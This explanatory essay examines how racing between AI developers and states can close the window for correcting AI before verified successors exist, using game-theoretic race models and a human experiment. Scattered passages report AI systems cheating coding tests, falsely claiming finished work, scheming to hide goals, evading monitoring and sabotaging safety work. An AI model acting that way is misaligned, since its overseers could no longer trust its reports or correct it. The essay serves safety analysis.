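# How competition between AI developers and states can cut short the time for correcting AI

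## The plan to keep AI correctable until trustworthy successors exist

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers in a large neural network until it scores well on some set of tasks, then test it to find out what it does. Sometimes it does things nobody wanted, and they fix it. The field of AI alignment studies how to get such systems to pursue what their developers intend. Much of this work concerns future systems far more capable than people, which developers may not be able to fix after training.

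One plan for getting through that transition, called the bridging strategy here, is for people to keep the ability to correct AI until AI systems have helped build successors that people have good reason to trust. After that, people would no longer need it. Researchers disagree about whether the technical part of this plan can work. Even if it can, the plan could fail because a rival company or state deploys a more capable system before anyone has finished checking the successors.

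### What correcting an AI system involves

To correct an AI system, somebody first has to notice a fault. The developer can then retrain the system to behave differently, restrict what it can do (by cutting off its internet access, say, or requiring a person's approval before it acts), or shut it down. The *correction window* is the period in which humans can still find and correct faults in the most capable AI systems anywhere. It can therefore close while a company still has its own AI firmly under control, if a more capable system elsewhere can no longer be corrected.

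Developers can often detect misbehavior in today's systems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites tests on coding tasks that no one could complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those rates are not reassuring, but the developers could measure them because they knew in advance that any claim of success would be false.

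That advantage disappears in research where nobody knows the right answer. Suppose an AI runs a hundred honesty tests on a new model and concludes that the model is safe. Someone then has to judge how much the tests reveal about the model's behaviour when the stakes are real, and people make such judgements badly. Training may make this worse, because if developers reward an AI for work that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems make mistakes no human colleague would think to look for. Their example is an AI that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and saves it under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

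The hardest fault to detect is scheming, in which an AI strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming AI has reason to do well on tests, and retraining may not stop it from scheming. In the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, an essay by the safety researcher Josh Clymer, one commenter argued that training against the visible signs of scheming probably just makes the AI better at it. Clymer proposed keeping one detection tool out of training and using it to check whether training against another tool had removed the scheming or only hidden it. The commenter doubted that developers could tell these two outcomes apart.

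Restricting an AI also works only up to some level of capability. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan by the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, calls the most capable AI on which control measures still work "Max-C". Beyond that point, either the AI can get around the measures, or the measures restrict it so much that it does little useful work. The second can happen even if the AI never resists, because an AI that waits for a person to read and approve every step is slower than one that does not, and the gap widens as the AI gets faster. Shutting a system down helps only if somebody knows it is time to do so and the system cannot prevent it.

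### Three steps from correction to trust

The bridging strategy starts from the claim that present-day methods can correct moderately capable AIs, meaning systems that can do serious research but can't defeat the people supervising them. The rest of the strategy depends on this claim. *What's the short timeline plan?* states the requirement that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research must not be successfully scheming.

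Next, those AIs do most of the work of building and checking their successors. Bowkis and colleagues describe a sequence of agents in which Agent N works with human researchers on methods for aligning Agent N+1. Together they produce a safety assessment, which is an estimate, given all the evidence, of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. Each agent has to assess only a successor slightly more capable than itself. Humans do less of the work over time. At first they choose the experiments and weigh the results, and later they act more like a funding body that reads reports from its grantees. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes that developers first automate the research they can check by experiment or formal proof, and then use a great deal of it to help automate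 the rest safely.

The last step is to stop relying on human correction. A *trustworthy successor* is an AI system, built largely by earlier AIs, that has passed enough checks for people to rely on it without being able to correct it. The *handoff* is the point at which AI systems take over building successors and making the main strategic decisions. Greenblatt gives the fullest account of the handoff, which he calls "deferring", in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The AIs he has in mind would still obey a designated group of humans, let that group change them or shut them down, and leave long-run decisions about values to it. But after the handoff, humans could no longer enforce any of this if the AIs turned out to be badly misaligned.

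Greenblatt hopes that trust can survive many generations of successors because good enough AIs would correct their own remaining flaws. If the first AIs to take over are sufficiently aligned, wise and competent, they would make the next ones more so, and small defects would shrink instead of growing. He is fairly confident that something like this exists but much less sure how hard it is to reach.

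In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, asked how humans who cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI to give good ones. He argued that rewarding the arguments they like would only teach the AI to repeat their errors. Clymer conceded that the humans at the start would not *control* the AIs at the end of the chain, but claimed that they could still justifiably trust them. He argued that developers should train AIs to revise their views as the most reasonable people do, not to repeat what people currently believe.

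That answer is coherent, but it depends on checking how an AI reasons, which is the sort of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get wrong. They also explain why later evidence may not correct such errors in time. Physicists believed in the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up, and the mistake did little harm. A mistaken safety assessment may come to light only after the developer has deployed a misaligned AI. So a developer may never finish the verification, or may sincerely but wrongly believe that it has finished.

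### Who holds the strategy

Versions of this plan are close to standard in the industry. According to the 80,000 Hours (2026) summary of its podcast interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, every major AI company intends to use AI to make powerful AI safe. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes Google's April 2025 safety plan as a similar approach that involves aligning a "bootstrapper" AI and depends on a series of conditions that all have to hold.

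Greenblatt's own support is heavily qualified. He thinks handing off to AIs only slightly above the minimum necessary capability is probably the best option for a developer that is badly rushed and cannot get more time, but he also says that a rushed handoff carries huge risks and that more time would be much better. The roadmap with Larsen assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and willing to slow down for several months, and still allows that the most likely outcome may be a takeover by misaligned AI. Both men treat the hurried version of the strategy as a fallback. They also helped write *AI 2040*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project that calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

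### Why the whole period may be short

*Research acceleration* is the factor by which AI systems speed up AI research compared with humans working without them. At a factor of three, a year's work takes four months. The AI2040 alignment roadmap treats a threefold acceleration of research labour as the start of the critical stage, because from about that point AIs are capable enough for scheming to be a serious concern and are also very useful for safety work.

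The factor could be far larger by the time of the handoff. In a Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt suggests that AIs no cleverer than the best human experts might run more than thirty times as fast as people. After the handoff, he imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies each working at perhaps fifty times human speed for months. At that speed, each copy would do twelve and a half years of work in three months. Some of that work would go into building better AIs, which would speed up the work further. In *The Checklist*, an earlier plan, Sam Bowman expected the phase in which AI speeds up both capability and safety research to begin gradually and possibly end abruptly.

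Checking a successor speeds up less than the work AIs can take over. Suppose, for illustration, that verification would take twelve months without AI help, with eight months for experiments and analysis that AIs can do and four for people to understand the results. If AIs did their part ten times faster, it would take about three and a half weeks, but the total would still be nearly five months. Even at a hundred times faster, the total would be slightly more than four months. Greenblatt makes the same point about real developers. He expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to make a handoff safe. He thinks testing would be a mess if they had only those few months, since it depends on human judgement that AIs cannot easily replace before the handoff.

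Work on capabilities suffers less from this, because a developer can usually see from a benchmark score whether a change helped. Greenblatt, however, expects plentiful thinking, as opposed to plentiful computer chips, to help safety research more than capability research, so a world full of fast AI researchers might favour safety. That seems plausible for the period after the handoff. Before the handoff, people still have to understand what the AIs have done, and the advantage may come too late to help them.

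### The timing condition

Three lengths of time, all counted from the same day, decide whether the strategy can succeed:

- **Verification time (V)** is the calendar time needed to build a successor and establish that people can trust it.
- **The technical limit (T)** is the time until a developer's own methods of correction stop working on its own systems.
- **The rival limit (R)** is the time until the actions of other developers or states end the correction window, whether they deploy a more capable system, steal one or force the developer to hurry.

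The correction window lasts for the shorter of T and R, and the strategy works only if verification fits inside it:

V ≤ min(T, R)

Suppose a developer's methods of correction will hold for 18 months (T = 18) and it needs 12 months to produce a verified successor (V = 12). Without competition, it would finish with six months to spare. But if a rival will end the window for correction after eight months (R = 8), the developer will run out of time four months before the successor is ready. Better methods of correction would not help, because even doubling T to 36 would leave the window at eight months. For the plan to succeed, the developer has to cut V to eight months, or somebody has to delay the rival limit to 12.

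The three quantities also depend on one another. T is the date at which AI reaches a certain level of capability, so a developer can postpone it indefinitely by not making its AI more capable. The roadmap therefore recommends pausing at "Min-H", the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff would be viable, so that the developer can spend the time on alignment. A pause there is comfortable only if Min-H lies below Max-C. Otherwise, control fails before AIs are good enough to take over the work, and the developer has to cross a range of capability in which it can neither correct its systems nor trust them. Greenblatt and Larsen would by default accept some of that risk to have more time at the level where AI help is most valuable.

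But pausing doesn't stop a rival. Racing ahead may delay R, but it brings T closer. If our developer sped up enough to move R from eight months to 13, but also moved T from 18 to ten, the window would grow to ten months, which is still too short for verification. Greenblatt acknowledges that outside threats may sometimes make it less risky overall to push capabilities past the point where anyone can be confident of the AI's alignment.

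A developer that runs out of time can also hand off to AIs without finishing the checks. In Greenblatt's account, the decision depends on whether deferring to the AIs looks better than the alternatives. If time is short enough, handing off could look better even when the AIs are probably scheming. The AIs would then be in charge without having become trustworthy successors.

Even a sound handoff must leave some of the developer's lead unspent, because the AIs that take over must still deal with rivals. Greenblatt guesses that after a good start they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, though he puts a question mark after the figure. If he is right, the developer with eight months before its rival catches up has about seven for verification. The roadmap assumes that competitors will overtake the leader within one to 12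 months, so a leader that needs a full year to verify its successor would run out of time even with a 12-month lead.

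## Four ways a rival's progress can end the correction window

A developer whose verification takes longer than the correction window will run out of time, but this can happen in different ways. A rival might release something dangerous, or the developer might cut verification short months earlier because it expects the rival to pull ahead. A measure that prevents one of these may not prevent the other.

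Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) describes a hypothetical responsible developer called Magma and lists three outcomes it might aim for. Magma's AIs could become capable and trustworthy enough to replace human safety researchers, which is how the bridging strategy is supposed to end. Governments or developers could coordinate a long pause. Or Magma could let its competitors overtake it, which Clymer calls self-destruction. He advises Magma to scale up its systems aggressively until AIs meaningfully speed up AI research, which means Magma would enter the dangerous period in a race it had helped to intensify.

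Suppose Magma, like the developer in the earlier example, needs 12 months for verification. Its *lead*, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability, is six months. The nearest rival would then need two more months to build a system nobody can correct, so the window closes in month eight.

### A rival deploys a system nobody can correct

In month six the rival reaches the capability Magma has today and keeps improving. By month eight the rival's AI can evade monitoring, or the rival has given it so much access and so little supervision that nobody could shut it down in time. The correction window has then closed, even though Magma can still correct its own systems. A careless developer may reach this point with less capable AI than Magma would, because its control measures are worse.

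Better checks on Magma's own AI would not prevent any of this, and tests showing that the rival's system is dangerous might not either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on cooperation and deterrence between AI developers, points out that people gain little by learning that a system is unsafe if they can't stop its release.

Only measures that change what the rival does can help. BlueDot Impact's *Global vulnerability* sorts these measures into three groups. Nonproliferation slows the spread of the capability to deploy dangerous AI, deterrence sets a penalty for deploying it, and assurance gives competitors credible reason to believe that nobody else is about to deploy it. Magma could also give away its control methods, but this would help only if the rival used them.

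### The careful developer cuts its own checks

*Race pressure* is the incentive to move faster or check less because a rival might get ahead. It can end the correction window even if the rival never builds anything dangerous.

Magma's managers expect a competitor to pass them in month eight, so they allow only eight months for checks that need 12. They might drop the slowest experiments or stop reviewing AIs' work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes the second possibility, in which competition pushes companies to delegate most of their software research to AI agents. This makes misalignment harder to notice and gives a misaligned agent the chance to sabotage safety work. Magma then deploys a successor that nobody has checked properly, and if that successor is scheming, Magma itself has ended the correction window.

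*Against racing to AGI* argues that hurrying also reduces the amount of AI labour devoted to safety. If racing doubles the speed of development, Magma might spend three months instead of six working with AIs of a given capability, and those AIs would do half as much safety research before more capable ones replace them.

Companies have already loosened their checks under competition, though with much less at stake. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, reported, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a pledge to halt development of models that might cross certain risk thresholds. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, it would no longer pause if it believed it did not lead its competitors, and it said that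 sticking rigidly to the old approach risked leaving it behind. Neither report identifies a fault that the longer process would have caught, and testing a product before release is a smaller job than verifying a successor.

A rule requiring every developer to run the same minimum checks would help here, because no one could gain time by skipping them. Reliable news of the rival's progress would also help if Magma has been overestimating it. Quicker verification helps most directly. A longer lead helps only if Magma uses the extra time for checking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should build up a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" parts of it for alignment work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether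 superintelligent AI would be aligned. Such a government might build up a lead without ever using it for alignment work.

### The verified successor arrives too late to matter

Magma might instead resist the pressure to rush and take the full 12 months, during which the rival overtakes it. Suppose the rival's system is not disastrous and its developer can still correct it. Humanity has not lost control yet, but whether it keeps control now depends much more on the rival's checks than on Magma's.

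When Magma finishes in month 12, its trustworthy successor is only as capable as the rival's systems were months earlier. If AI speeds up research tenfold, a four-month gap equals 40 months of progress at the pace of human researchers. By then, customers and governments will be relying on the rival's systems, and the rival will be deciding what to build next. Magma could start again on a more capable successor, but it would have to verify that one too while the rival moved further ahead. The correction window closes when the rival hands off to AIs it has not verified.

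More thorough verification makes this worse because it takes longer. Magma needs a way to get its work to whoever is in front. It could, for instance, publish its methods, merge with the rival, or write its checks so that another company can run them on a different model. Slowing the rival would also help. Keeping its safety findings secret to protect its lead would be self-defeating once it had lost that lead.

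### An outsider steals, seizes or stops the project

A trained model is a large file of numbers. A thief who copies Magma's file gets the model's capabilities without the monitoring Magma built around it, and Magma's six-month lead over the thief immediately shrinks to almost nothing. The obvious remedy is strong security rather than faster development, since a more advanced model is more worth stealing.

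Security cannot protect Magma from its own government, which can use the law. City AM reported that during a dispute in February 2026 over military uses of Anthropic's models, the US defence secretary threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could also have led to measures under the Defense Production Act. That law gives the president broad powers over private industry. If officials took over Magma's project in month five, the 12-month verification plan would continue only if they wanted it to. Reaching an understanding with the government beforehand about who decides when a system is ready would help more than improving security.

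A government can also order a developer to stop. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their safeguards. Anthropic responded by suspending access for all customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order a first for US export-control powers. Access returned on July 1, about three weeks later, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. That order restricted who could use finished models. An order to stop developing new ones would keep the correction window open longer if it applied to every developer, but if it applied only to Magma, the lead would pass to the next company, which might be less careful.

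Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that foreign adversaries may take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see its AI development as a severe enough threat, even if AI could never give it the power they fear. A longer lead would not protect Magma from such action and might provoke it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States try to show it would not use AI to threaten other nations' survival.

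### The argument, premise by premise

Theft and seizure can ruin Magma's plan even if no competitor is any good at building AI. The more common worry is about rivals' own progress, and it can be set out as an argument:

1. Rivals will reach the leader's present capability within the lead.
2. Verifying a successor takes longer than the lead.
3. The rivals will not stop, and nobody will stop them.
4. Either what they deploy will be dangerous, or the leader will hurry in response to them.
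5. So the correction window will close before anyone has verified a trustworthy successor.

Premise 1 is true by the definition of a lead, so applying it to the real world requires an estimate of how long the lead is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave rough estimates in November 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported him as saying that US companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

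The first two premises don't fully support the conclusion. A rival ends the window when it builds a system that people can't correct, not when it matches Magma's present systems, which people can still correct. In Magma's case, going from the present systems to one beyond correction takes two more months. So the conclusion holds only if verification takes longer than the lead plus the time the rival needs for that further step. A developer that is behind on capability but only slightly behind on safety might give Magma a fair amount of extra time. The further step would take less time if AIs were accelerating the rival's research too.

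Greenblatt's planning suggests that premise 2 is a real concern. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he allows ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, and one to three years if the US government secures the time. A leading company acting alone gets two to nine months, and the handoff it manages may be "janky". These figures are planning assumptions and don't establish how long verification takes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that even if new capabilities arrive faster than people can assess them, existing safeguards may already cover the new behaviour, and a developer can delay deployment until it has better ones. But only the rival can decide to delay its own deployment, which brings in premise 3.

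Recent events give some reason to doubt premise 3. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission. Two months later Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. By then Amodei had publicly called for *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

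Still, these were small steps. A rival that held off for six weeks would move Magma's deadline from eight months to about nine and a half, but Magma needs 12. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal product decision, and the company hoped to train further models on the same base. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi urged Anthropic to reciprocate by releasing no new top-level models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up first. OpenAI's restraint did not lead to a pause of that length. A new Mythos model came out on November 9, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's pause. Amodei maintains that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

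As for premise 4, a rival's system need not be dangerous. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on choices such as how carefully developers train a model and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If a rival is careful, the first half of the premise is false, but the second half could still be true because Magma may not know this.

The conclusion isn't certain. If premise 1 (with a realistic number filled in) has an 80% chance of being true, and each later premise has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is about 41%. That is still a large risk for a strategy whose technical part might have worked.

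### Four test cases

If Magma were the only AI developer in the world, no rival could cut short its time for correcting AI. Many people who are pessimistic about the present situation would be much more hopeful in that case. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that we are not on course to have that time. Yudkowsky does not claim in *AGI Ruin* that alignment is impossible for human scientists with 100 years and unlimited retries. A sole developer would have the years but not the retries, because if it wrongly concluded that its successor was trustworthy and handed over control, it might have no chance to reverse the decision. It could also rush even without rivals, out of impatience or for money.

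The correction window can close even when both rivals are careful. Suppose two companies like Magma are equally cautious and equally advanced, but neither can see what the other is doing. Neither wants to deploy an unverified system, and each would willingly spend 12 months on verification if it knew the other was doing the same. But each knows that some companies would rush and can't rule out that its rival is one of them, so each may cut back its checks as a precaution. To avoid this, they need a way to see each other's schedules rather than more caution.

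This is close to the complaint in Tech Trenches' post about Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the training run or will see the new one. Tech Trenches does concede that Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk, and takes this as evidence that the company postponed something. A rival deciding whether to spend another four months on safety would want better evidence of the delay.

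A follower that can only copy the leader is less of a threat than one that can advance on its own. *Drafting* is a follower's gains from the leader's work, through copied outputs, published ideas, cheaper data or theft. If drafting were the rival's only source of progress, it would stay six months behind Magma while Magma kept advancing, and it would stop when Magma stopped. Magma could pause at a level where its methods of correction still worked, take its 12 months, and never face anything more capable than its own systems. Premises 1 and 3 would be true and the conclusion false, because the rival would never get past the level that people can correct. This holds only if nobody steals a more advanced model that Magma has built but not released. The rival may also fail to copy the safeguards, in which case it could lose control of a system that Magma would have handled safely.

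Real followers copy the leader but also make progress of their own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. On those figures, following closely cuts their lag by about half. If American developers paused, Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from, but they would keep advancing.

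The last case is a developer that is three years behind Magma and has no interest in safety. It will not stop, and what it eventually deploys will be dangerous. But the argument fails here at premise 2, because a three-year lead gives Magma plenty of time to verify a successor in 12 months. A rival's recklessness matters only if the rival is close enough. Magma can lose that lead, however. If the follower steals Magma's model in month three, it catches up at once and still doesn't care about safety. Even if the lead holds, Magma can't pause indefinitely, and after three years somebody will have to deal with the follower's system.

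### Would rivals hold back?

An AI that escapes human control threatens its own developer along with everyone else, so it seems odd to assume that rivals would deploy one. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that a developer that sees the danger may well prefer to go slowly as long as its competitors do. Assuming that competitors will defect can cause them to defect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project thinks China could plausibly agree to a joint slowdown, partly because China has similar concerns about disruption and existential risk.

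This is a good reason not to assume that premise 3 always holds. But Carlsmith also allows for an actor that doesn't believe in the risk and rushes whatever anyone else does. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the research charity GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, thinks such actors are common. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he doesn't believe that developers all wish they could slow down, because too many of them want to race. A rival that very much wants to avoid disaster can also be wrong about whether its system will cause one.

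If three developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, there would be a 73% chance that all three held back. With ten developers, the chance would be 35%. The objection is therefore much more persuasive while only a few companies can build such systems.

### Could trusted AIs contain a rival's system?

If Magma's AIs were trustworthy and stronger than the rival's, they might limit the damage by patching security holes before the rival's system exploited them, watching for stray copies of it, and helping governments respond. Greenblatt's guess that a good handoff would probably succeed with only a month of lead left depends on something like this.

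In month eight, Magma has not yet finished verifying any successor, so it has no AIs that it can trust to act without supervision. Its AIs are probably also weaker than the rival's, because Magma paused to check them while the rival kept going. Magma could still use them for defence under human supervision, such as patching software, where people can test whether a patch works. But against a system that had already escaped human control, waiting for human approval could take too long.

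Containing an escaped system is also different from stopping a rival's project before it produces one. A company has no authority to stop a rival's project. A government might, but a rival state that expected Magma's AIs to shut down its project would have the motive for preventive action that Patell and Guest describe. Containment is a reasonable hope for a leader that has already completed a sound handoff, but it does little for one that is still four months from completing it.

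### Does second place still count?

Finally, a verified successor might be useful even if it arrives second, depending on what arrived first. If the rival's system has already seized the computers and resources it needs to keep people from interfering, a trustworthy AI in month 12 can't do much. If the rival's system is still under control, or has escaped but remains limited, a four-month delay may be tolerable. Magma's successor could look for faults in the rival's AI, strengthen defences, and give governments advice they have reason to trust.

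Magma could also influence the leader while behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. Zvi notes that a company can do this from second place, and complains that Anthropic's effort to stay at the front encourages others to race.

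That makes Clymer's third outcome less strange than the word "self-destruction" suggests. Carlsmith calls a similar choice "dropping out of the race" and observes that a company that does this can keep producing safety research for everyone, probably with a larger share of its resources. Developers still in the race remain as dangerous as before, except where they use that research.

Suppose Magma believes that racing on with reduced checks carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and that letting its rival pass carries a 35% risk if the rival uses Magma's safety work and a 45% risk if it doesn't. Letting the rival pass then lowers the risk only if Magma thinks the rival is more likely than not to use the work.

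## Why developers that see the danger may still hurry

Magma's managers may cut back on safety checks even if they know it is dangerous. If a careless rival is about to win, they may estimate that hurrying a little and winning instead would lower the total risk. The rival's managers can reason the same way about Magma. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps to show when this reasoning leads both companies to take risks that neither wants.

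### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, presents a simple model that later work still starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so taking precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the other teams' AIs never matter.

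The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is *enmity*, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose Magma has an enmity of only 0.2, and its rival is on course to win with a safety level of 0.3. If Magma loses, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If it can win by cutting its own safety from 0.9 to 0.5, its expected payoff is 0.5. Given what the rival is doing, this cut also makes the world safer, because the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 50%. But the rival is now losing, and it may have a reason to cut its own safety further.

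Armstrong and his co-authors look for the point where this stops, a Nash equilibrium, at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the answer depends on the gap between the top two, which they call Δ (delta). The leader chooses

s = Δ / e

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

The formula follows from what the second team could gain by overtaking. If the leader chooses safety level s, a follower that is Δ behind can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it loses. The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ / e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

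If enmity is 0.5, a leader with a small lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, it chooses 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. If the leader with the small lead chose a safer level of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.25 if it lost.

In this model, one unit of capability is what a team gives up by taking complete precautions instead of none. If complete precautions delay a team by 12 months, a lead of 0.1 is about five weeks and a lead of 0.4 is nearly five months. Magma's six-month lead would be 0.5. That is enough for complete safety if the rival's enmity is 0.5, but at an enmity of 1 Magma would accept an even chance of disaster.

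### What teams know about each other

The risk also depends on what the teams know. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of s = µ / (e × n), where n is the number of teams. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway. The chance of that is 1 in n, so each team has less to lose from a cut when there are more teams.

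If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from the paper's formulas when µ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
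| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row, and halving enmity lowers it or leaves it at zero. Extra teams can lower the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

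*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

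In the Armstrong model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race doesn't cut safety as if it were. Knowing every team's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own. For two teams at µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% in the first case and 56% in the second. In 2013 the three researchers thought that teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. That is much less true now that there are public test scores.

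Secrecy about progress can make it harder for developers to sustain restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's actions and can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. When the firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the Armstrong model, teams choose a safety level only once, so they can't respond to each other. Real developers change their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to secrecy. Still, as the Armstrong model predicts, two developers who discover that they are almost level may become more reckless.

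### SAFE and UNSAFE moves

Another family of models divides the race into rounds. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which is slower and costs something, or UNSAFE, which is faster and free. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, describe a version in which players earn a little every round and the first to finish wins a large prize. A player that always plays UNSAFE moves s times as fast as one that always plays SAFE, but may lose all its gains in a disaster.

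When the prize is close and large, the outcome depends mainly on how likely that disaster is. Two players who are always unsafe finish s times sooner than two safe players but keep the prize only if no disaster happens, so they do worse once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s. Unsafe play can still spread above that level because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Developers who copy whatever has been working settle on safety only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off safe at any risk above 33%, but unsafe play still spreads at any risk below 78%.

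When the prize is far away, the earnings from each round matter more, and at low levels of risk developers may be more cautious than is good for everyone. Cimpeanu and his colleagues also find that developers play unsafely less often when a few of them have many more connections to competitors than the rest.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people played such a game. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, 340 finished. Each participant acted as a technology company racing against one other participant. A SAFE move took a player forward one step and an UNSAFE move one and a half. In each round, players earned one point each if both chose SAFE and two each if both chose UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the UNSAFE player earned 2.4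 and the SAFE player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played UNSAFE half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

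From the second round on, participants played UNSAFE 64% of the time in the 10% group and about 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that participants would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the participants didn't. Their general appetite for risk, which the experimenters tested with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

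The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. A player's odds of choosing UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also chose UNSAFE more often than players who were ahead, which Fernández Domingos and Han attribute to a fear of falling behind.

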